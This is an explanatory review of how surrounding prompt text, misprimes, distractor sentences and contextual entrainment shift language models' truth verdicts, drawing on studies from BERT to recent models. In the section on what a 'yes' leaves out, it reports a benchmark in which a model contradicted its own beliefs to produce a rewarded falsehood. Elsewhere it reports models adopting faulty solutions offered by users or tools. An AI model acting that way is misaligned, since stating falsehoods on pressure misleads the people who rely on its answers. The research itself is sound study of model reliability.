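# How surrounding prompt context and priming sway a language model's truth verdicts

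## What a truth verdict is and when context should change it

A language model is a program that takes a text prompt and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. People use these models to check news claims or steps in an argument by giving them a statement and asking whether it is true. The answer depends on the statement, but it can also depend on anything else in the prompt, such as a solved example, a remark by the user, or text the model produced earlier. This matters most when the statement belongs to a longer argument, because the checker then has to choose whether to judge it alone or as part of that argument.

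### From probabilities to a verdict

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) use the prompt "New Orleans is in" to show how a model predicts the next token. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a chain of layers, where later tokens take in information from earlier ones. It then assigns a probability to every possible next token, and "Louisiana" should get a much higher one than "banana". Information from anywhere in the prompt can reach that last calculation, so the design does not isolate the statement being judged from the text before it.

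To obtain a truth verdict, a researcher writes an instruction ("Is the following statement true or false?"), adds the statement *s*, and reads off the probabilities of the tokens "true" and "false". These rarely sum to one, since some probability goes to other openings such as "It" or "This". The usual remedy is to divide by their sum:

p(true | s) = P("true" | s) / [P("true" | s) + P("false" | s)]

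If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.42 and "false" 0.18, the verdict is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.18) = 0.70. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) rescale the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect" this way in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. The division discards the total probability the model gave to the two words. Raw probabilities of 0.042 and 0.018 also give 0.70, although they total only 0.06.

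There are other ways to get a number. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put each question to a model twenty times and count the correct answers. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, ask the model to write out a probability. This is convenient but coarse, because models that did so used fewer than a hundred distinct values. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, so even when a check excludes outside text, the verdict still follows text the model wrote itself.

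### What a "yes" leaves out

Much of this research uses the word "believes" in a limited sense. In *Entailer*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) adopt the working definition that a model believes X if it answers "yes" to "Is X true?". This definition is easy to apply, and they note that others are possible.

A truth verdict requires very little of a model, less than a belief does. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) expect a system that believes eagles are birds to give the same answer when the question is paraphrased, and to get the implications right (eagles lay eggs, eagles have feathers). Philosophers often go further and tie belief to action. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's view that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Herrmann and Levinstein instead look for an internal marker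 of truth that meets four standards: accuracy, coherence (a statement and its negation should not both come out true), uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the marker helps determine the output. A model can answer "yes" without meeting any of these four standards.

A model's "yes" can also differ from the answer it gives to neutral questions. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as a belief only if it stays consistent across several neutral questions. It then puts the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood, such as drafting a misleading press statement. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, contradicted its own neutral answer in 44.5% of cases. The surrounding text changed what the model wrote, but that is poor evidence that it changed the model's belief.

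A strong model's single answer seems to reflect something stable. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in each of three settings (kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and predicting social-science experiments). They fitted one hidden number per case to some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models, and far less often for weaker ones. A single verdict is best read as a noisy measurement of that hidden number.

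*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) separates the content of a belief, which is the prediction a model gives now, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that prediction is worth. Two states can give the same prediction and then shift by different amounts after the same sixteen observations. Even a well-measured verdict of 0.9 in a fresh prompt therefore does not show how easily other text will change it.

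### Measuring the shift

Call the surrounding text *c*. The context shift is the difference between the in-context and the isolated verdict on the scale of log-odds:

shift = logit p(true | s, c) − logit p(true | s), where logit p = ln[p / (1 − p)]

With rescaled verdicts, the logit is the logarithm of the ratio of P("true") to P("false"). A flip is a shift that moves the verdict across 0.5.

The size of a shift doesn't determine whether the verdict flips, as two invented cases show. Suppose a model assigns "Copper conducts electricity" a probability of 0.99 alone and 0.80 after some other text. The log-odds fall from 4.60 to 1.39, a shift of −3.21, but the verdict is still "true". The same model assigns "Most ferns prefer acid soil" 0.52 alone and 0.47 in context. That shift is only −0.20, about a sixteenth as large, but it changes the verdict from "true" to "false". A study that counts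 only flips would record the second case but not the first.

Log-odds have a further advantage. Under Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a probability, the correct shift is

ln[P(c | s is true) / P(c | s is false)]

The starting verdict cancels out, leaving only how much more likely the text would be if the statement were true than if it were false. The statistician I. J. Good called this quantity the weight of evidence, and Igoe and colleagues compute it from a model's stated probabilities before and after each new finding. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, use a more general form that compares any two answers. When those answers are "true" and "false", this form is the context shift. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, make a similar before-and-after comparison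 over whole conversations.

### When the verdict ought to move

In many cases, Bayes' rule tells us how much the context should shift the verdict. An unrelated sentence, for example, has a likelihood ratio of one, so it should not shift the verdict at all. Other cases need more thought because some texts change which question the model is answering.

| Text before the statement | Statement | Should the verdict change? |
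|---|---|---|
| Evidence: "The lab found copper in all six samples." | "Sample 4 contains copper." | Yes |
| A clue to an ambiguous word: "Mercury is the planet nearest the Sun." | "Mercury is a metal." | Yes, from true to false |
| A referent for a pronoun: "A spider sat in the web." | "It has eight legs." | Yes |
| An instruction to suppose: "Suppose that cats lay eggs." | "Kittens hatch." | Yes, within the supposition |
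| An unrelated sentence: "The Danube flows into the Black Sea." | "Copper conducts electricity." | No |
| A stray word: "Wood." | "Copper conducts electricity." | No |
| Four solved examples, all answered "false" | "Copper conducts electricity." | No |

In the Mercury and spider rows, the earlier sentence determines what the statement means but gives the model no new information about the world. Without that sentence, the verdict was about a different claim, or about no definite claim. Rewriting the statement so that its meaning is clear on its own fixes the problem.

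Supposing that a claim is true is also different from judging it true. Tafjord and colleagues asked paid annotators to judge arguments in two passes, first on whether each fact was true, then on whether the conclusion would follow if the facts were true. The second pass required them to suspend disbelief, so "dogs can fly" follows from "dogs are animals" and "animals can fly". It becomes a problem when a model answers this way without being asked to suppose anything.

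The last row of the table is less clear-cut if someone drew the examples at random from the same pool as the new statement. Four "false" answers in a row would then be weak evidence that the pool holds mostly falsehoods. That might justify a small change to a doubtful verdict, but it should barely affect a confident one, such as the verdict about copper.

Even when context should change a verdict, a model can change it too much. Igoe and colleagues gave models up to sixteen experimental results bearing on a biological hypothesis and compared the size of each update with how the hypotheses turned out. Every model updated too much. Qwen3, an open model answering without written reasoning, made updates about eight times larger than the outcomes justified. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overshot by less. The order of the findings also made a difference, though it should not have, since the evidence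 was the same.

Irrelevant context should not change a verdict. Schouten and colleagues test this by putting an unrelated premise or a string of random characters before a hypothesis, which should leave the hypothesis's probability unchanged. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) identifies a more harmful kind of irrelevant text, a coherent sentence from another domain that contains a conspicuous wrong answer. Such sentences lower a model's support for the right answer without providing any evidence against it.

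Context can substantially change a model's performance on individual questions while barely changing its average accuracy. Zhang and colleagues placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before benchmark questions. GPT-5.4's overall accuracy changed by at most 2.1 percentage points across four benchmarks. But on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the worst-affected tenth of questions lost 26.2 points on average, while other questions gained. Results tended to shift more on questions where a model was already unsure, though the link was modest. The link also held on the log-odds scale, so it isn't only due to uncertain answers having more room to move.

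Psychologists use the word "priming" for a related effect in people, in which an earlier stimulus changes the response to a later one, often without the person noticing. In 1971, David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt found that people recognised a pair of words faster when the two were related, as with "bread" and "butter". Priming can also affect judgments of truth. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino reported in 1977 that people rated plausible statements as more likely to be true after encountering them in earlier sessions. Language model researchers borrowed the word because the behaviour is similar, but this does not imply a shared mechanism. The similarity is also limited, since a person who reads "Wood." before "Copper conducts electricity" may take a moment longer to answer but is unlikely to change the answer.

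### The bare assertion as testimony

The table leaves out the most contested case. Suppose a prompt states, without a source or argument, "Copper does not conduct electricity", and then asks whether it does. One could treat the statement as noise that should not change the verdict, or as testimony, since people learn most of what they know from being told and somebody presumably wrote the sentence for a reason.

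Kawada and Kellis give a formula for how much a rational reader should update on a source's claim. For a true-or-false question, the shift in log-odds reduces to ln[r / (1 − r)], where *r* is the chance that the source is right. For a source that is right nine times in ten, the shift is 2.20. If the model's isolated verdict is 0.99, that source's denial should lower it to about 0.92, which does not flip the verdict. If the isolated verdict is 0.50, the same denial should lower it to 0.10. A source that is right only half the time should not change either verdict. The dispute over bare assertions is therefore largely about *r*, which the model has little basis for estimating when a sentence's origin is unknown.

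The models in their experiments fell short of this standard in two ways. When someone proposed an answer to an arithmetic problem, nine open-weight models kept only 20 to 65% of their prior log-odds between candidate answers, whereas a rational reader would keep all of them. The models also accepted a wrong number more often, by a median of about 18 percentage points, when it was introduced with "my calculator showed" rather than "I believe the answer is", although anyone can type either phrase.

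Another of their tests used logic puzzles in which a proposed solution is easy to check. Qwen3-32B rejected every faulty solution when it judged them in isolation, with room to work. But it adopted all of the same faulty solutions when a user or a tool offered them while it was solving the puzzles. Adopting an answer is different from calling a statement true, so the result does not carry over directly to truth verdicts. It does show that a model can correctly reject a claim in isolation and still use it when given it during a task.

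Schouten and colleagues describe two policies a model might follow when a premise precedes a hypothesis. It can take the premise as true because the text asserts it, or it can rely on its own estimate of whether the premise is true. Changing "this premise is correct" to "this premise is incorrect" should matter a great deal under the first policy but not at all under the second. Both policies are defensible, but a model that responds to premises cannot fully satisfy both.

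The testimonial reading is weakest where the model itself wrote the assertion. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from rereading its own opinion, but real models sometimes benefit from it. Kassner and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether swallows have gills. When given its own earlier answer that swallows are not fish, it correctly answered "no". The earlier answer added no new fact, but it led the model to use a relevant one. If that answer had been wrong, including it could have led to another wrong answer in the same way.

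### Proofs in ordinary sentences

Models write assertions of this kind in quantity when they explain their answers. One orderly form of explanation is the entailment tree, a proof in ordinary sentences in which premises support a conclusion and may have premises of their own beneath them. Tafjord and colleagues give this one:

- **Hypothesis:** A magnet will stick to a belt buckle.
  - Premise: A magnet will stick to magnetic metals.
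  - Premise: A belt buckle is sometimes magnetic.
    - Premise: A belt buckle is made of metal.
    - Premise: Metal is sometimes magnetic.

The tree supports its hypothesis if every sentence at the tips of the branches is true and every step upward is valid. Both conditions need checking, because a model trained to produce premises will produce them for any hypothesis, even a false one. For the false hypothesis that a rabbit has six legs, an early version of the Entailer system offered "A rabbit is an animal" and "Animals have six legs". The inference is valid, but the second premise is plainly false. No reference work lists every everyday sentence a model might produce, so the easiest way to check the premises is to use the model itself. Entailer asks the model whether each premise is true and discards proofs with any premise the model labels false.

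That vetting can catch the premise about six-legged animals only if the model judges it on its merits, rather than accepting it because the sentence beside it sounds reasonable. This is a reason to ask about each premise alone. But a premise's meaning can also depend on the sentences around it. In another of Entailer's faulty proofs, the conclusion that new leaves begin to grow in fall rests on "During fall, old leaves begin to fall" and "New leaves begin to grow". The second premise is true when read alone, since new leaves grow every spring, but directly after the first it reads as a false claim about fall.

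## Misprimed questions: one wrong word before a factual sentence

A model may be right to change its verdict on a sentence when a nearby premise can change what the sentence means, but a stray word gives it no good reason to. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) put single wrong words before factual sentences with a blank in them, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". They expected a person to ignore the first word and answer "fly", but the language model BERT-large answered "talk". They called the stray word a misprime, after priming experiments in psychology. They published the paper at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2020.

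BERT, which Google released in 2018, is much more limited than the models people now ask for verdicts. Google trained it to fill in words blanked out of ordinary text, using the words on both sides of the gap. Without extra training, it can only rank words for a blank, not answer "true" or "false", so researchers test its knowledge with cloze questions, which are factual sentences with the key word missing.

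### The questions and the four kinds of misprime

The questions came from LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), a collection that Fabio Petroni and colleagues introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). Most of its facts start as a subject, a relation and an object, which a template such as "X was born in Y" turns into a sentence with the subject in place of X and a blank in place of Y. The model ranks every word in a fixed vocabulary for the blank, and Kassner and Schütze counted an answer as correct if the right word came first.

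LAMA draws on four sources. Google-RE covers people's birth dates, birthplaces and places of death, T-REx covers 41 relations from Wikidata, ConceptNet supplies commonsense facts, and SQuAD supplies 305 reworded quiz-style questions. Kassner and Schütze used only questions that BERT-large already answered correctly, and they excluded correct answers from the misprimes. They then made four versions.

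| Version | Where the misprime comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A random word | "Dinosaurs? Munich is located in ___." |
| B | The right answer to another question about the same relation | "Somalia? Munich is located in ___." |
| C | A wrong answer that BERT-large itself ranked highly | "Prussia? Munich is located in ___." |
| D | As C, with 20 neutral sentences in between | "Prussia? This is great. Good to know. (and so on) Munich is located in ___." |

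For version C, the wrong answer had to be at least 30% less probable than the right one, so that a misprime couldn't change the answer just because the two were nearly tied.

Kassner and Schütze selected only questions that BERT-large answered correctly without a misprime, so its score started at 100%. The next table shows how many percentage points it lost in each version. Each subject has its own answer in a one-to-one relation, such as country and capital, while many subjects share an answer in a many-to-one relation. SQuAD has no version B because its questions don't fall into relations.

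| Questions | Facts | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx, one-to-one | 661 | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 7,034 | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 2,774 | 26.6 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
| Google-RE, birthplace | 386 | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| Google-RE, date of birth | 25 | 72.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 88.0 |
| Google-RE, place of death | 88 | 14.8 | 47.1 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
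| SQuAD | 51 | 33.3 | – | 68.6 | 60.8 |
| ConceptNet | 146 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 |
| All facts pooled (calculated from the rows above) | 11,165 | 22.8 | 48.5 | 59.9 | 44.1 |

The pooled row is calculated from the paper's table, and T-REx supplies 94% of its facts. A random word, such as "Dinosaurs?", lowered the score by about 23 points, a wrong word of the right type by about 49, and the model's own runner-up by about 60. The plausibility of the wrong word therefore mattered more than its mere presence, although 23 points is still a large drop.

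Putting twenty neutral sentences between the wrong word and the factual sentence reduced the pooled loss by about a quarter, to 44 points, but made almost no difference to the questions about where people were born or died. The longest of these prompts had only 89 tokens, which is very short by current standards. No test used the neutral sentences without the wrong word, so they may have caused some of the 44-point loss.

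### Kiev and Moscow

One birthplace question was "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ___", and the right answer is Moscow. The paper gives BERT-large's answers as log-probabilities, where 0 means certainty and each drop of 0.7 halves the probability.

| Prompt | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misprime | Moscow −1.2 (about 0.30) | Kiev −1.6 (0.20) | Odessa −2.5 (0.08) |
| "Kiev?" | Kiev −0.0 (nearly 1) | Moscow −6.1 (0.002) | Vilnius −7.0 (0.001) |

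Adding the word "Kiev" and a question mark took Moscow from one and a half times as likely as Kiev to about 450 times less likely, a shift of 6.5 in the log-odds between the two cities. To justify a shift that large under Bayes' rule, the added text would have to be more than 600 times as likely if Alexine came from Kiev as if he came from Moscow, and a city name with a question mark can't be nearly that informative.

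Other misprimes changed the probabilities but not the top answer. After "Pigeon? A beagle is a type of ___", BERT-large still ranked "dog" first, but the word's log-probability fell from −0.1 to −1.3, barely ahead of "pigeon" at −1.4. The precision figures don't reflect this drop because the top answer was still correct. Putting "Secular?" before a question about the Quran had little effect, and "religious" remained well ahead.

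### How much of the loss to blame on the wrong word

The test included only questions the model had already answered correctly, so accuracy could only fall from 100%, and the design could not detect wrong answers becoming right. Some of the 23-point loss in version A might have occurred with any odd text placed before questions the model had only just got right.

A fairer comparison is between one added word and another. *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2020) makes this point about mispriming, and its own experiments always compare a related word with an unrelated one. By the same reasoning, the effect of the wrong word's plausibility in the pooled figures above is C minus A, or about 37 points.

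A second reason for doubt is that the misprimes lowered accuracy most on the kinds of question BERT was worst at to begin with. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (Petroni, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) reports BERT-large's accuracy on LAMA before any selection: 74.5% on one-to-one questions, 34.2% on many-to-one questions and 16.1% on questions about birthplaces. Version C lowered accuracy on these three groups by 30, 60 and 99.5 points respectively.

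Some of the "known" birthplaces were probably lucky guesses. A model can guess "Moscow" from a Russian-sounding name, and *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists easily guessed names among the standard criticisms of LAMA. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that masked models' answers closely track what they predict from the template with no subject filled in. In such cases a misprime replaces one guess with another, which is less worrying than losing a fact.

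Kassner and Schütze also assumed, without testing anyone, that people would ignore the misprimes. The psychology paper *Memory and truth* partly supports this. People who had first answered a question correctly, and then saw false feedback labelled as false, recalled the right answer 99% of the time. BERT, however, was given no label marking "Kiev?" as wrong. Earlier experiments had also found that false feedback did harm correct answers, which the paper attributes to people's doubts about whether their first answer was true.

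### Other early tests of priming and distraction

Misra and colleagues took 2,112 word triples that psychologists had used to study priming in people. Each triple has a target such as "pilot", a related word ("airplane") and an unrelated one ("table"). They put one of the two words before a sentence with the target blanked out ("airplane. I want to become a ___") and measured the related word's advantage in bits:

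facilitation = log₂ [P(target | related word, sentence) / P(target | unrelated word, sentence)]

Each target appeared in eleven sentences, from one that gave no clue to the missing word to others that almost determined it. In the vague sentences, the related word made BERT more likely to produce the target. This effect weakened as the sentences became more informative, and in the most informative ones the related word often made the target less likely than it was with no added word. For "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast", BERT-large gave "bacon" a probability of 0.78 after "meteorite". After "pork", "bacon" dropped out of the top five and "eggs" came first. A related word can thus displace the right answer without becoming the answer itself, unlike in the Kiev example.

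Petroni and colleagues tested whole passages as context. BERT-large answered 30.5% of LAMA questions correctly with no context, 42.8% with passages retrieved by a search system, and 63.6% with a Wikipedia passage about the subject, which often contained the answer. The researchers also tried adversarial passages, each taken from another question about the same relation, so that it contained a plausible wrong answer attached to a different subject. Accuracy with these was 30.0%, barely lower than with no context.

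That robustness depended on formatting. BERT can take its input as two marked segments, and Petroni and colleagues had put the question in one and the passage in the other. When they ran the two together, the adversarial passages lowered BERT's accuracy by 12.4 points, or about two-fifths. They suggest that BERT may have learned to disregard segments that don't belong, because its developers had also trained it to recognise whether one segment follows another in a real document. BERT classified only 10 to 14% of the adversarial passages as following their question, against over 94% of the helpful ones. RoBERTa, a successor trained without this task, was more easily misled.

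The half-point loss in the separated format is the net result of changes in both directions. On T-REx, adversarial passages changed the answer for the worse on 3.7% of questions and for the better on 3.3%.

In the third study, *Sorting through the noise*, Pandia and Ettinger (2021) tested whether models could retain a new fact from the prompt. They wrote 40,928 items like "Sebastian lives in France. The capital of Sebastian's country is ___". In this simple form, all eight models, from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, ranked "Paris" above the other capitals. Pandia and Ettinger then added up to three distractors, some related to the question ("Rowan lives in Indonesia") and some unrelated ("Rowan drives a car").

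A single related distractor caused most of the drop in the right answer's probability, and further ones added little. Each unrelated distractor lowered the probability a little more. Related distractors had much less effect when they came before the person in question. GPT-2 was also affected, and it reads only from left to right, as current chat models do, so the weakness isn't limited to BERT's way of filling gaps. RoBERTa-large was affected least, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones trained the same way.

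Newer models still show some of this sensitivity. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave models text that contradicted facts they had memorised, and found that the phrasing of the question or unrelated prose could change how much they relied on memory.

### Negation, and a BERT that did judge truth

In the other half of their paper, which bears more directly on truth, Kassner and Schütze inserted "not" into the LAMA questions and compared the answers. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and was slightly more confident in the second case. On the many-to-one relations in T-REx, its first choice was the same with and without "not" 45% of the time. These answers are more naturally read as associations between words than as assertions, since otherwise BERT would be asserting both a fact and its denial. The mispriming results fit that reading too.

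Kassner and Schütze then built a small artificial dataset to test whether BERT could learn negation at all. It had 200 subjects in ten groups and 20 adjectives in pairs of opposites, and the subjects in each group shared their properties. They trained a smaller BERT from scratch on equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, holding some sentences back. The model filled in the blanks correctly for about 90% of the sentences it had seen but only about 20% of those it hadn't.

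They also trained BERT to classify the sentences of this world as true or false, and it got every unseen sentence right. The test was easy because each false sentence was a true one with "not" added or removed, and no misprimes preceded the sentences. Still, it shows that a model can fail badly at filling in blanks about a set of facts while the same kind of model, trained to give verdicts, judges those facts perfectly.

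### From filling a blank to judging truth

A misprimed cloze question tests which word BERT predicts, not whether it judges a statement to be true. BERT had to name some word because LAMA offers no way to abstain. Kassner and Schütze call this a key problem, and they found no probability threshold that would separate sound answers from unsound ones. A model that would have said "I don't know" about Alexine's birthplace is scored as if the misprime had changed its answer from Moscow.

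A misprime can also affect the two tasks differently. In a cloze question, "Kiev" is a possible answer, so anything that makes it more likely also makes the model less likely to answer "Moscow". *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that later models also favour words that have already appeared in the prompt, as the next section explains. But "Kiev" isn't a possible answer to "Is it true that Anatoly Alexine was born in Moscow?" To flip that verdict, the misprime would have to change the model's assessment of the claim. The effect would probably be smaller, and a stray "false" might do more harm than a stray city name. Kassner and Schütze didn't test this, because they never asked the models for a verdict.

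Even without a misleading word in the prompt, a model's completions often disagree with its yes-or-no verdicts. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the log-odds a model gives an answer as a completion with the log-odds of "yes" over "no" when the model is asked whether that answer is right. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, gave "fruit" as its most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of", yet answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit. For category questions like this one, the correlation between the two scores was 0.76 across right and wrong answers together, and 0.55 across right answers alone. For right answers to trivia questions, it was only 0.19. A drop in a completion's probability is therefore a poor guide to how the verdict changes.

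Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found a similar divergence in tests of linguistic knowledge. The further a question about a sentence was from plain next-word prediction, the less closely models' answers matched their underlying word probabilities. The answers were also generally a worse measure of the models' linguistic knowledge, so asking for a judgment does not always work better than measuring probabilities.

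Recent evidence suggests that models' verdicts on facts are more robust than their ability to produce those facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as that a made-up medicine cures a made-up disease. The models could recognise a fact as correct before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original ones collapsed, while their verdicts declined more slowly. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same gap between recognising and producing facts when tested on real but thinly documented ones, such as older basketball scores. The verdicts' robustness to further training may not extend to misleading words in a prompt.

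A model's verdicts can also contradict each other. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a changed answer, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one. In a cloze question, only one city can fill the blank, so Kiev can become more likely only if other cities become less likely. Separate yes-or-no questions have no such limit, so a model could accept both "Alexine was born in Kiev" and "Alexine was born in Moscow."

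## Why words already in the prompt become more likely

BERT answered "Kiev" after reading "Kiev", and newer models that read only from left to right show the same tendency. Jingcheng Niu and colleagues named this tendency contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. A model gives a higher probability to any token already in the prompt, even one unrelated to the question.

### Four kinds of context

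Niu and colleagues used LRE, a collection of facts in the same subject, relation and object form as LAMA. They put a short context before each question and tracked two words, the correct answer and a distractor taken from the context. For "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are ___", where the answer is "orange", the contexts looked like this:

| Kind of context | Example | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
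| Related: a true fact of the same kind | "On the inside, bananas are white." | white |
| Irrelevant: a true fact of another kind | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Ottawa |
| Random: a single word | "Promotion" | Promotion |
| Counterfactual: a false claim about another subject | "On the inside, bananas are green." | green |

Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every token a raw score called a logit. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. Niu and colleagues compared the logits with and without the context in five models: GPT-2 XL, two sizes of Llama 2, and the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The base version has learned only to predict text, while developers trained the instruct version further to follow instructions.

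The distractor's logit rose in all five models and in every kind of context. Its probability typically started between 0.001% and 0.1%, and could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. These are the averages for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Context | Distractor's logit | Distractor's probability | Correct answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 8.9 → 13.0 | 0.5% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | 3.1 → 8.0 | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
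| Random | 3.2 → 7.2 | 0.03% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

Putting a word like "Ottawa" in the prompt made the model about thirty times more likely to give it as the colour of a mango, but the probability was still only one in 400. Entrainment is therefore easy to detect in cases where it almost never changes the answer. It matters more when the distractor was already a plausible answer. Putting the single word "Asia" before "Greece is located on the continent of" was enough to distract Llama-3.1-8B.

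False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. Before the question about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raised the likelihood of "Africa" by more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the likelihood of "Asia". Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment doesn't require meaning, since random words cause it, but that meaning affects its size.

A "distracting" sentence can also make the correct answer more likely. Llama-3.1-8B's top completions of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", both reasonable endings. After the sentence "In Russia, the primary language is Russian", the top completions were "Spanish", "Spain" and the first piece of "Castilian". Across all the questions about a country's language, a related sentence raised the correct answer's average probability from 23% to 56%. Irrelevant sentences raised it by the same amount, while random words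 lowered it slightly. The improvement may therefore come more from the sentence's form than its topic, since any plain factual sentence makes another one more likely to follow.

### Copying without a repeated prefix

Researchers already knew that models can copy from a prompt using induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied them in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If a prompt contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, an induction head attends to B and makes it more likely to come next. The pattern need not make sense. If "Category 40 ids node struction" appears early in a prompt and "Category 40 ids node" appears later, the model predicts "struction".

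Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, looked for induction heads in Llama-3-8B by giving it random sequences of tokens. For each head, they measured the attention from each token to the token that had followed its earlier copy. About 3% of the heads averaged 0.3 or higher, and some reached 0.98. Copying is spread across more heads than finding the match is. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment in which copying declined almost linearly as researchers removed heads one by one, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute to it.

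Entrainment doesn't need a repeated prefix. The word "Promotion" occurs once, at the start of the prompt, so there is no text before it that could match the text before the blank. The random words are the best evidence of this, because the other contexts often do repeat a prefix. In the mango example, "are" comes just before "white" and again just before the blank, so an induction head could also make "white" more likely.

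### From single words to whole sentences

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, asked whether a whole sentence also becomes more likely once it has appeared in the prompt. Suppose the context *c* is "Paris is part of France" and the question *q* is "Which country is Tokyo in?" They calculated how likely the model was to answer with the context sentence itself, token by token, and compared this with the same calculation when the prompt held only the question:

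entrainment = mean over *i* of ln P(cᵢ | c, q, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁) − mean over *i* of ln P(cᵢ | q, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the sentence's *i*-th token. Taking the mean makes long and short sentences comparable. A second measure, called distraction, applies the same formula to a sentence that is not in the prompt, such as the correct answer. Despite its name, distraction can be positive, which means the context made that sentence more likely.

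Across the six models examined most closely, entrainment on factual questions averaged 2.02, which means each token of the repeated sentence became about 7.5 times as likely. A six-token sentence therefore became roughly 180,000 times as likely, though from a tiny starting probability. Part of this increase is probably ordinary induction copying. Once the calculation has supplied "Paris" as the first word of the answer, the text matches the start of the earlier sentence, and an induction head can copy the rest, "is part of France".

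Liu and Chu also let the models answer freely and checked whether the right answer appeared in the text:

| Text before the question | Average accuracy, six models | Llama-3.1-8B, base | Llama-3.1-8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| A true statement about another subject | 55.9% | 44.7% | 73.0% |
| A false statement about the same subject | 46.5% | 22.4% | 55.3% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 69.8% | 75.4% | 80.8% |

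The 18-point drop in accuracy after a true statement about another subject is the clearest sign of a fault, because "Paris is part of France" is no reason to change an answer about Tokyo. The larger drop after "Tokyo is part of France" is harder to interpret, because the model could be repeating words it has seen or treating the sentence as evidence about Tokyo. Instruct models also lost accuracy, but less than base models in all three families tested.

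### What happens in larger models

Two studies from 2026 measured how entrainment changes with model size, counted in parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested seven Cerebras-GPT models, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and six Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion. They fitted a power law, E(N) = a·Nᵇ, to the rise in the distractor's logit, where N is the number of parameters. A negative *b* means entrainment weakens as models grow.

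| Context before "The capital of Germany is" | *b*, Cerebras-GPT | *b*, Pythia | Logit rise, 111 million | Logit rise, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −0.33 | −0.26 | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related: "The capital of France is Paris." | −0.14 | −0.09 | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Irrelevant: "Dolphins are mammals." | +0.09 | +0.08 | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Random: "Telescope." | +0.22 | +0.16 | 0.82 | 1.97 |

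With an exponent of −0.33, a model ten times larger shows a bit less than half the rise, while with +0.22 it shows about 1.7 times the rise. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns from the prompt and at rejecting content that conflicts with what they have learned. A false claim about Germany's capital triggers both abilities. The word "telescope" makes no claim, so there is nothing to reject, and only the improvement in copying affects the result. Their explanation fits the numbers, but they did not look inside the models to test it.

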